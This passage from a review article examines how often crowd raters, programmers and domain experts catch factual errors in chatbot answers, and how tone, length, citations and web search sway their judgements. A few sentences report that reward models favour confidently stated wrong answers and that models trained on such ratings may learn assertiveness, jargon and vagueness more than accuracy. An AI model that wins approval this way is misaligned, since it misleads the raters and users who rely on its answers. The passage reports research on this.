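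The GPT-5 judge could not fully replace the annotators. In about 170 of the 834 sections, general practitioners found an error that GPT-5 had not flagged, usually after an annotator had raised a doubt.

The 2% precision mentioned earlier comes from using only the annotators' unanimous labels as the reference. GPT-5 found five of the six errors in those labels but flagged roughly 250 sections in total. Most of the sections counted as false alarms contained real errors that every annotator had missed.

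### What people say about the answer as a whole

Companies often ask raters for an overall verdict instead of a list of faulty passages. The annotators gave such a verdict before checking each answer section by section. A score of 3 meant that the medical claims were accurate, 2 that the answer was mostly accurate with some errors, and 1 that it contained false or misleading statements. The correlation between an answer's average score and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39.

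Cecil and Freedman compared scores and errors in 241 answers of one or two sections and 217 longer ones. The most common rating for short answers in which every section was faulty was "fully accurate". Several longer answers received the top score from everyone who rated them, although more than half of their sections contained an error. The annotators also agreed little about whole answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16).

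The scale itself causes part of the mismatch, because an answer with one minor error in eight sections and an answer with four can both reasonably receive a 2. But an answer that is wrong throughout does not merit a 3 on this scale, so annotators who gave it a 3 must have missed the errors or not regarded them as errors.

### Errors missing from existing datasets

If first readings miss this many errors, older datasets that rely on them should contain unlabelled ones. Several research groups have rechecked those datasets.

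In *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), clinical specialists labelled 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The answers came from five models, including the small and now dated Llama-2 Chat 7B, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which reused the dataset. Cecil and Freedman ran their LLM judge on the answers and sent general practitioners 124 sections where the judge disagreed with the published labels. The judge had flagged 65 of these sections when the specialists had not, and the practitioners upheld 51 of those flags (the 78% reported earlier).

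Some of the upheld errors were trivial. One answer described a patient lying with her feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb through the abdomen. But another said that mild bleeding after the procedure is normal, which the practitioner who reviewed it rated as a major error. The original specialists were looking for statements that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed the stirrups and chosen not to flag them, but that does not explain why they didn't flag the claim about bleeding.

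The original specialists had labeled the remaining 59 sections as containing errors, but the judge had not flagged them. The general practitioners upheld only 32 of those labels (54%). The published labels therefore seem to include false alarms as well as omissions, although a specialist in prenatal care may sometimes have understood an error better than the general practitioner who overruled it. The re-check covered only the 124 sections where the specialists and the judge disagreed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of all errors the specialists caught.

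In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) hired crowd raters to write the original labels for DeFacto, a dataset of short news summaries. The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk for $12 an hour and first had to pass a test of three sample tasks. They saw each summary next to its source article and decided whether the article supported everything in it. They also had to explain their verdict, pick a sentence from the article as evidence and correct any faulty summary. One person labelled each summary, and two more people labelled 100 of them to measure agreement.

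Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined 1,650 of these summaries. They asked GPT-4o to list as many possible inconsistencies as it could, then judged each candidate themselves. They found at least one inconsistency in 128 of 500 summaries that crowd raters had labelled consistent. The number of known errors in the sample rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries because they could not settle whether a candidate was an error. Their totals imply that 88 of these came from the 500 labelled consistent.

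One summary reported that England's Martin Durrant had won his first BDO world title by beating Australia's Scott Noppert. The crowd rater noticed that the article did not mention the BDO, a darts organisation, but missed that it also did not give Noppert's nationality. Under DeFacto's rule, including the nationality counts as an error even if Noppert is Australian.

The 128 in 500 figure is compatible with a much higher detection rate than in the medical results. Crowd raters had found errors in 1,821 of the 2,561 summaries in the full dataset and passed the other 740. If about 26% of those 740 were faulty and the raters' own flags were right, they caught 1,821 faulty summaries and missed about 190, a recall of 91%. Counting the undecidable summaries as faulty would lower recall to 85%. For individual errors, recall was about 76% (1,627 of 2,131). The true figure is probably lower, since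 GPT-4o won't have proposed every error the raters missed. With ordinary prompts, it found at most 56% of the errors on the final list.

The crowd raters in DeFacto therefore did far better than the trained annotators in the medical study. They compared a summary of about one sentence with a single article and had to write down a reason for every verdict. They also had good reason to expect errors, since they judged seven in ten of the summaries to be faulty. The medical annotators had to search for their own sources and read about eight sections per answer, and they had been told that most answers would be accurate. People without subject knowledge can evidently catch most errors when the text is short and the evidence is provided, but raters of long chatbot answers seldom have either advantage.

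In two other collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, the original labels missed some errors and marked some correct summaries as faulty. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two of the researchers reviewed 141 conflicts. Both models had flagged an error in 44 summaries labelled error-free, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 43 of them. Both models had found no error in another 40 summaries labelled faulty, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 27.

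The models look better in those numbers than they would have in a blind review. The reviewers saw the models' reasons along with the original label, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons can influence a decision. When the two reviewers could not agree, a vote that included each model's verdict decided the final label. In the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues relabelled, when models were more than 95% confident that an existing label was wrong, it was wrong in over two thirds of cases. That rate is high, but a person would still need to reject many of the models' confident objections.

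The answers in *RAGTruth* (2024), which models wrote from supplied documents, are longer and so closer to ordinary chatbot use. The annotators held degrees in subjects such as English or communications and earned $25 an hour. Two of them read each answer, and they agreed on whether it contained an error 91.8% of the time. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared their labels with a refined version of the dataset. The refined labels mark at least one error in 676 answers that the original annotators had passed as clean, and add 3,540 faulty passages overall. Many are small departures from the source, such as a wrong total or an inference stated as fact, so the count depends on how strictly one applies the rule that every detail needs support.

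Raters have also missed errors in data that a company used to train its models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise other models' answers, mainly computer code. They then ran these critics on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks did not involve code. However, a count of confirmed errors does not measure what share of all errors the raters missed.

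## Does a confident style hide errors from raters?

Crowd raters report fewer errors in answers that sound confident. The largest measured effect comes from a 2023 experiment in which raters, with their verdicts combined, caught at most 9% of the factually wrong answers when the tone was assertive and at most 57% when it was cautious. The models were weak by present standards and the researchers checked few answers themselves, but later experiments mostly found smaller effects in the same direction.

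### Assertive and cautious answers to the same tasks

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, such as how to make sloe gin. They varied the style of the answers with instructions that raters did not see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to reply with caution and uncertainty. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline version left the style open. The models produced 1,500 answers.

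The crowd raters were native English speakers on Prolific whose earlier work had all been approved. They saw a prompt with two answers and marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevant material and false statements. Their instructions were to check facts using Wikipedia or Google.

The raters earned £0.60 per pair, and the median rater made more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on each pair. In that time they had to read both answers (and, for the summaries, a news article), then give 14 verdicts on errors and an overall quality score for each answer. Few could have looked up more than one or two facts.

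The three researchers also checked 300 of the answers. They call their labels "expert", although they study language models and were not experts in the subjects of the answers. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the task.

| Style | Marked factually wrong by crowd raters | Marked factually wrong by the researchers | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
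| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Hosking and colleagues did not report recall, but the two error rates set an upper limit on it. The researchers found factual errors in 246 of every 1,000 assertive answers, while the crowd marked errors in 22. Even if all 22 marks were right, the crowd caught only 9% of the wrong answers. If a quarter of the marks were false alarms, recall would be about 7%.

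This calculation assumes that the answers the researchers checked were typical, because the crowd rated all 1,500 and the researchers checked only a fifth of them. The researchers' percentages match 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group. With numbers this small, the ceiling for assertive answers could be anywhere from 6% to 14% by chance alone. The ceiling for cautious answers could be as low as 29%, still twice the top of the assertive range.

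The ceilings also apply to a group verdict, not to individual raters. About four people marked each answer, and the crowd's figure is based on their majority verdict, with ties counted as half. If each of four raters independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, this method would record a detection rate of only about 22%. Individual raters may therefore have noticed somewhat more errors than the table shows.

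The 57% for cautious answers is probably too high. Raters marked these answers wrong three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in them. Some raters may have taken the cautious wording as a sign of error, which would have produced false alarms. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, so the two groups differed in more than tone.

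Complex language, by contrast, made little difference to the crowd's verdicts. Long words and technical terms do not seem to have made raters trust an answer more.

An attention check earlier in the study suggests how tone could affect judgements about facts. Raters sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence each separate judgement.

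### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested people with relevant skills and better ways to check answers. They showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Each question had one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Participants rated the correctness of both without being told which was which. They could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

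The programmers missed 39% of the incorrect answers, a recall of 61% for whole answers. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or about four minutes per pair of answers. All of them tested code from at least one answer, and four said they had compared the two answers to see which made more sense.

Kabir and colleagues asked their 12 participants why they had missed errors. Seven said the explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. With 12 participants, only a strong link would have shown up.

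These interviews are weaker evidence about style than the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, because Kabir and colleagues did not vary the style of the answers and people can be wrong about why they believed something. The study also used only eight questions, and ChatGPT answered five of them incorrectly, so one or two unusually deceptive answers could have changed the rate a lot. The 61% is best read as a rough figure for people who know the field and can test what they are told.

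### Changing the tone and nothing else

Telling a model to sound assertive can change what it claims as well as its tone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by editing individual words. They planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short scenario. They then made each explanation hedged ("perhaps", "might"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), which hardly changed its length.

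Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates combine flawed and flawless explanations, so they don't measure recall, the share of flawed explanations that workers flagged. Workers also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless explanations, so the lower rate for confident explanations could partly come from fewer false alarms.

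Confident wording seems to have made the workers less critical of the reasoning, but they did not agree more with the conclusion or say they trusted the system more. A developer who only asked users how much they trusted an answer would have missed the effect.

The workers' opinion of the conclusion mattered more than tone. When an explanation had no planted flaw, 4% reported an error if the conclusion matched the source dataset's moral verdict, and 27% did if it contradicted that verdict. Raters who disliked one thing about a text found fault with the rest, as also happened with the irrelevant answers that Hosking and colleagues used. This is probably more common with moral judgements than with dates or dosages.

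A confidence label next to the text can have a similar effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment with answers about gardening and mathematics. Participants gave answers labelled "high confidence" a mean accuracy rating of 3.77 and those labelled "low confidence" 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small.

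### When a hedge helps

Models can sound confident when they are wrong, so a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to say how sure they were while answering multiple-choice questions in five languages. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it expressed with strong certainty, and those answers were only slightly more accurate than the ones it worded less strongly. The two smaller Llama 3.1 models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers, and their accuracy had almost no relation to their tone.

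People respond to expressions of doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people on Prolific to estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini was correct. Participants were much less confident in an explanation that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure".

The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well participants separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 when shown the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors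 that the explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, but the multiple-choice participants did not choose better answers themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

The benefit of hedging depends on where the hedges go. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers hedged exactly those turns in a joint task that they knew were wrong. Participants' acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the researchers instead used an automatic measure of uncertainty to place the hedges, some errors went unhedged, and acceptance of those rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small,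 but readers who have learned to expect a warning would plausibly be less careful when there is none.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied length, showing each participant three formats on different questions. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. The others were a short explanation of roughly 24 to 34 words and a long one of roughly 64 to 115. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

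This fits the earlier finding that Mechanical Turk workers preferred long answers with several major planted errors to short correct ones. A fuller explanation doesn't necessarily give raters more to check, because someone who doesn't know the subject may just see more text that looks competent.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern with GPT-5. They paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge the model's solutions to 15 reasoning problems. In seven solutions, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the previous steps. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the faulty short solutions, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones.

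The study provides little evidence about the effect of length. Each problem came with a solution of only one length, and the seven faulty solutions were divided among three lengths, leaving two or three in each group. The medium ones may have had more obvious mistakes. Even the "long" solutions had no more than 150 words. The low detection rates are still notable, because the participants were well-paid professionals who knew they were judging correctness, and the contradiction was on the page.

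### How much factual errors lower a preference score

A noticed error affects training only if it lowers the answer's overall score. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to score answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. They fitted a regression that predicted each score from ten kinds of error marked by a separate group of crowd raters. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

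Part of the reason may be that the crowd's error labels were so incomplete, since missing or inaccurate labels tend to pull the weight a regression estimates for errors towards zero. But for training, the result is much the same whether raters missed an error or noticed it and didn't care, because the false answer gets a high score either way. Asking raters to check for specific errors before scoring did strengthen the link between errors and scores.

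Scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), perhaps partly because better answers sound more assertive. However, answers written under the assertive instruction also scored slightly above the baseline, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which probably explains some of its low scores.

Raters can reward style without saying they value it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 crowd workers gave to 29,347 answers in 2023. In a survey, the workers had rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, were at least as strongly related to their ratings of the answers as text-based measures of the qualities it did cover.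 Those measures were based on wording and could not establish whether a statement was true, so the study doesn't show that the workers ignored errors they had seen.

The best evidence that raters do value accuracy comes from Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had a language model score the accuracy of both answers in 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that accuracy was the most valued attribute, ahead of length and formatting, although its weight varied widely between users and prompts. Their statistical model assumed that a less accurate answer is never better, so the study estimated the size of the effect but did not test its direction. Arena users may also know more about their own questions than a crowd rater knows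 about someone else's.

Citations can also make an answer seem credible. In *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on answers with web sources, citations that were irrelevant to the claim attracted votes almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many voters evidently did not open the links. But in *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for questions about scientific literature, users preferred correctly attributed citations, and length affected their votes less than half as much as in Search Arena.

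If scores reward an assured tone more reliably than they penalise false statements, training a model on them should increase its assertiveness more than its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found an early sign of this in Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, which sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

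Tests of reward models, which learn to predict human ratings during RLHF, provide more direct evidence. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed uncertainty. Adding uncertainty to correct answers also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Reward models can also exaggerate human preferences. Four tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favoured jargon and vague statements more than human judges did, so a language model trained against them could learn to use more of both than its raters wanted.

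## How much does web search help non-expert raters?

Access to outside evidence raises non-experts' accuracy on short claims by about 7 to 14 percentage points. Nobody appears to have measured the gain on long answers, which would require giving crowd raters the same answers with and without search. In the closest experiment, by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, search results lowered raters' trust in fabricated answers, but those answers were only two or three sentences long.

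Comparing separate studies can't show how much web search helps. Without a search tool, crowd raters in the 2024 experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues detected 25% of minor fabrications. In an experiment reported in *GenAudit* (2024), participants who had the source article found 62.2% of the errors planted in news summaries. Having the evidence probably explains some of that difference, but the second group had also passed a qualification task, knew they were looking for errors and could check every claim against one article. A different pair of studies would make search look useless, since raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were told to use Google or Wikipedia and still flagged few errors.

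### Short claims with and without evidence

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowd raters on Prolific 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset in which people had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool others. One false claim was "The Bee Gees went on tour eleven times." Some raters saw only the claims. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages picked by a retrieval program, or an explanation that ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) had written from those passages.

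| Help given | Accuracy, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Raters would score 50% by guessing, so those without help knew little about these claims. The passages helped a lot, but raters who had them still got more than a quarter of the claims wrong. Ten passages came to nearly 1,900 words, and raters averaged two and a half minutes per claim, so they must have skimmed.

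ChatGPT's explanations produced the same accuracy in about one minute per claim, but they misled raters when they were wrong, a problem known as over-reliance. On those claims, raters did worse than people who had no help. When raters saw the passages alongside the explanation, their accuracy on those claims was 43%, still below the 54% that raters achieved with the passages alone. When ChatGPT argued both sides, accuracy on the same claims rose to 56%, but accuracy on the claims ChatGPT had originally got right was only 73%. The ChatGPT model tested, GPT-3.5, is far weaker than current models, which would make fewer mistakes on claims like these. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would be any better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

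Raters in that experiment did not have to write a query or choose a page, whereas some raters in *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did their own searching. The study recruited 48 people at four levels of education to judge 140 short Chinese news claims. Some worked alone, some used Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and the rest had help from GPT-4o.

| Education | Older claims, alone | Older claims, with Baidu | Newer claims, alone | Newer claims, with Baidu |
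|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 58.3% | 68.7% | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| Middle school | 65.7% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| Undergraduate | 71.7% | 82.3% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Master's student | 73.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |

Accuracy was higher with Baidu in all eight comparisons, by an average of 10 points. Participants with a middle-school education did better with Baidu than master's students did without it. However, each percentage comes from only about three people, so the differences between rows are uncertain. The material also favoured search, because Guo and colleagues collected their claims from websites that debunk rumours, so a page refuting a false claim was often available. There will rarely be a page refuting a detail that a chatbot has just invented.

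The largest of these experiments used whole news articles. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups, all of which rated how misleading an article was on a seven-point scale. One group rated the article right after opening it. Another first had to search for evidence and submit their search terms and the best link they found. The third group reviewed links that the searchers had submitted.

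Resnick and colleagues compared workers' ratings with those of four journalists. The correlation between one worker's ratings and one journalist's was 0.46 when the worker did no research, and 0.52 when the worker either searched the web or used other people's links. The correlation between two journalists was 0.65, so research closed about a third of the gap between how well a worker agreed with a journalist and how well two journalists agreed with each other.

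Part of that gain could have come from differences in who stayed in the experiment. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research, so the searchers who remained may have been unusually careful. But 39% of the people assigned to review links passed, nearly the same share as in the no-research group, and they improved just as much as the searchers. Selection probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Both research groups also earned $1 per article, while the no-research group earned 50 cents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from any effect of the higher pay.

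An overall gain in accuracy also doesn't show whether raters catch more errors, which is what a developer most wants to know. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), students' accuracy on true news items rose by 69% after they searched. The researchers found no comparable improvement on false items, although they warned that their sample may have been too small to detect one. If the same is true of crowd raters, search would mainly stop them from flagging true statements and would hardly change the share of errors they catch. But the lower ratings that Nahar, Lee and colleagues recorded for fabricated answers suggest that search also helps with false statements, at least when the answer is short.

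### Researching one sentence at a time

The best data on crowd raters who research real chatbot output come from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to a representative sample of user prompts around the end of 2023. The errors therefore occurred naturally, though the model is now old. In one illustrative item, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", where "these elements" are phosphorus and nitrogen.

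In the first wave, 475 raters on Prolific did their own online research and were right 75.1% of the time. They worked under better conditions than most crowd raters, with hourly pay and instructions to put quality ahead of quantity. They also had to answer every question in a short comprehension quiz correctly before starting.

The 75.1% is an accuracy, and it can't be converted into a detection rate because Jain and colleagues report neither the share of sentences that were inaccurate nor separate scores for accurate and inaccurate ones. If 20% of the sentences were inaccurate, a rater could score about 75% by catching none of them and wrongly flagging 6% of the accurate sentences, or by catching all of them and wrongly flagging 31% of the accurate ones.

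The scoring rules add further uncertainty. Raters who said they couldn't confidently assess a sentence were counted as wrong, so the score doesn't distinguish doubt from error. People also produced the reference labels, so some of those may be wrong.

In a later wave, after many people in the rater pool had gained practice, unassisted raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the same sentences, with about 30% fewer wrong verdicts than before. The pace fell from 25.2 sentences an hour to 13.0, although the second figure averages four versions of the task, three of which included AI assistance. Raters may have improved because they had learned to check facts, or because they spent nearly twice as long on each sentence. Returning raters may also have been better at the task from the start.

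A wave in between hints that more time was not the whole explanation. Raters in that wave checked only sentences on which DeepMind's automated checker had low confidence, at a pace of 14.2 sentences an hour. Unassisted raters scored 67.3% on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, compared with 74.1% on the same sentences in the last wave, when the overall pace was similar. The comparison is rough because raters in the last wave also had easier sentences to check and may have saved time on those to spend on the hard ones.

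A bonus did not produce the same improvement. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did seem to help on the sentences that the automated checker got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though that result was only just statistically significant.

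### The time needed for a whole answer

Checking a 30-sentence answer would take 71 minutes at the first wave's pace of about 2.4 minutes a sentence, and 138 minutes at the later pace. Gienapp and colleagues paid their crowd raters $13.20 an hour. At that rate, one person's check of one answer would cost about $16 at the faster pace and $30 at the slower one. Their raters spent 1 minute 40 seconds on a pair of answers.

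These estimates may be too high for an answer on a single topic. A rater could check several sentences against one good web page, would need to understand the question only once, and could skip the sentences that contain nothing to check. But even if this halved the time, a full check at the faster pace would take more than half an hour.

Most raters therefore have to choose which statements to look up. In ten minutes, someone working at the faster pace could research four sentences out of 30. Four sentences chosen at random would contain an average of 13% of the errors. To do much better, the rater has to sense which statements are likely to be false before searching, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject. Letting raters search may therefore do little to raise the detection rate when time is short.

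### Correcting the answer instead of marking it

The format of the task can also affect how carefully people check. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct false statements directly in the text of Chinese chatbot answers, using a word processor that recorded every change. Half could check facts with Google and half with GPT-4o connected to a search tool. The 150 answers came from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset whose creators had selected answers that seemed to contain errors. Earlier annotators, who had access only to Wikipedia, had marked the faulty passages in the same answers.

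Liu, Chen and colleagues counted the tokens (short units of text) that people had marked or changed in an average answer. The result depended on how many annotators had to agree before a token counted.

| Agreement required | Tokens identified by marking | Tokens identified by rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

The researchers conclude that rewriting helps people find more errors, but their experiment measured how much text people changed. It had no reference labels, so it couldn't measure what share of the errors they found. The conclusion is still plausible, because someone who has to write a correct sentence must do more than suspect that the original is wrong.

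The text a participant changes can differ a lot from the text someone marking errors would highlight. One answer said that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. Someone marking errors might have highlighted only the title.

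The rewriters also had better search tools than the markers. Each answer had four rewriters but up to six markers, and unanimity is easier to reach among four people. Group size therefore explains part of the gap in the last row of the table.

Participants with Google deleted an average of 3,667 tokens across their 15 answers, and those with GPT-4o deleted 3,442, which was not a significant difference. Both groups took about an hour, or four minutes per answer. DeepMind's raters needed more than two minutes for a single sentence, so the participants probably did not research every claim. Those without a computing background deleted about 25% more than those with one. The researchers suggest that many of them had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions. Every participant had a search tool, so the experiment provides no estimate of how much searching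 helped.

### How searches fail

For a search to reveal an error, the rater has to decide to look up the statement, find a page that settles the question, recognise that the page is reliable and read it correctly. Suppose a rater looks up half of the false statements in an answer, finds a reliable page for 80% of those and reads that page correctly 80% of the time. Searching would then reveal only 32% of the errors.

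The unusable screenshots in the experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues suggest that some raters don't get past the first step. Others, like some of the statistics learners described earlier, look up only what seems wrong, so they don't check the errors that sound right. Requiring raters to submit a link, as Resnick and colleagues did, is one way to make sure they at least open a search engine.

Raters who do search may choose search terms that lead them back to the false claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on false news articles and found that searching online to check an article could make people more likely to believe it. They suspect that people copied distinctive phrases from the article into their searches. Reliable outlets tend not to use those phrases, so the search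 engine returned other unreliable pages that repeated the story.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the search logs from one of those experiments. Of 765 queries about misleading articles, 354 (46%) came from people who ended up believing the article. Their queries shared more words with the headline than the queries of people who rejected the article. They also made fewer queries per session (1.5 compared with 1.8), and their results came from sources with slightly lower quality ratings. These are correlations, and they could partly arise because people who already believed the story made little effort to test it. The researchers also added search advice to the interface, but it had only a limited effect on how people searched.

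False news may be unusually hard to check by searching, because other websites often repeat it. If a chatbot invents a book title, a search for that title will probably return nothing relevant. The rater then has to decide whether the book doesn't exist or is merely obscure. The problem that Aslett and colleagues describe is more likely when a chatbot repeats a popular myth, since many pages will agree with it.

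Searching can also help raters judge false material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Health authorities and journalists had published a lot about false COVID-19 claims, so good evidence was probably easier to find than it would be for a newly published article or an obscure detail in a chatbot's answer.

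The choice of page also matters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowd raters used a search engine to check politicians' statements. The raters tried to find reliable sources and did not always pick the top result, but they tended to choose one from the first page, so their verdicts depended heavily on what the search engine placed there. In earlier research reviewed by Elsweiler and colleagues, people were less likely to answer a question correctly when the results favoured the wrong answer, and they tended to trust whichever view appeared most often.

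Raters can misread the evidence even when a search finds a good page. Si and colleagues examined cases in which raters gave the wrong verdict despite having both Wikipedia passages and a correct explanation from ChatGPT. In 38% of these cases the rater misinterpreted the evidence, and in 29% the evidence was insufficient and the rater had to guess. One rater read passages that mentioned only a couple of Bee Gees tours, found nothing about eleven, and still judged the claim true. Raters who had passages were fairly confident in their wrong verdicts, whereas those who saw only the claims knew they were mostly guessing.

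The participants in *GenAudit* did not need to search, but still missed nearly four in ten of the planted errors. Careful reading seems to explain some of the difference between raters. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of statements about COVID-19, crowd raters had to justify each verdict and link to a web page. Those whose justification included text copied from the page tended to make slightly smaller errors than those who wrote something else, perhaps because they had read the page.

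## Do domain experts catch more?

When radiologists and people without medical training read the same hospital reports, the radiologists found about twice as many errors. Expertise doesn't always help that much. PhD students who checked AI-written reports on their own specialties missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals flagged fewer faulty sections than students or AI researchers did.

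### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with very different kinds of knowledge. Sometimes the experts are a paper's own authors, like the three researchers who rechecked answers for Hosking and colleagues. They knew the labelling rules best, but may have known no more than a crowd rater about a topic such as making sloe gin. Wu and Aji's experts needed a master's degree, in any subject. Other studies recruit people who work in the field, such as the general practitioners who reviewed chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis. General practitioners have medical training but may see few patients with that disease. The strictest definition requires published research on the topic.

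Raters who know the labelling rules and experts in the subject should be good at finding different errors. Raters who know the rules will notice when a summary adds a detail missing from its source, which takes no subject knowledge. An expert may recognise that a dose is ten times too high. Neither group has much of an advantage with a wrong citation, because even a specialist usually has to look it up.

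### Radiologists and laypeople reading the same reports

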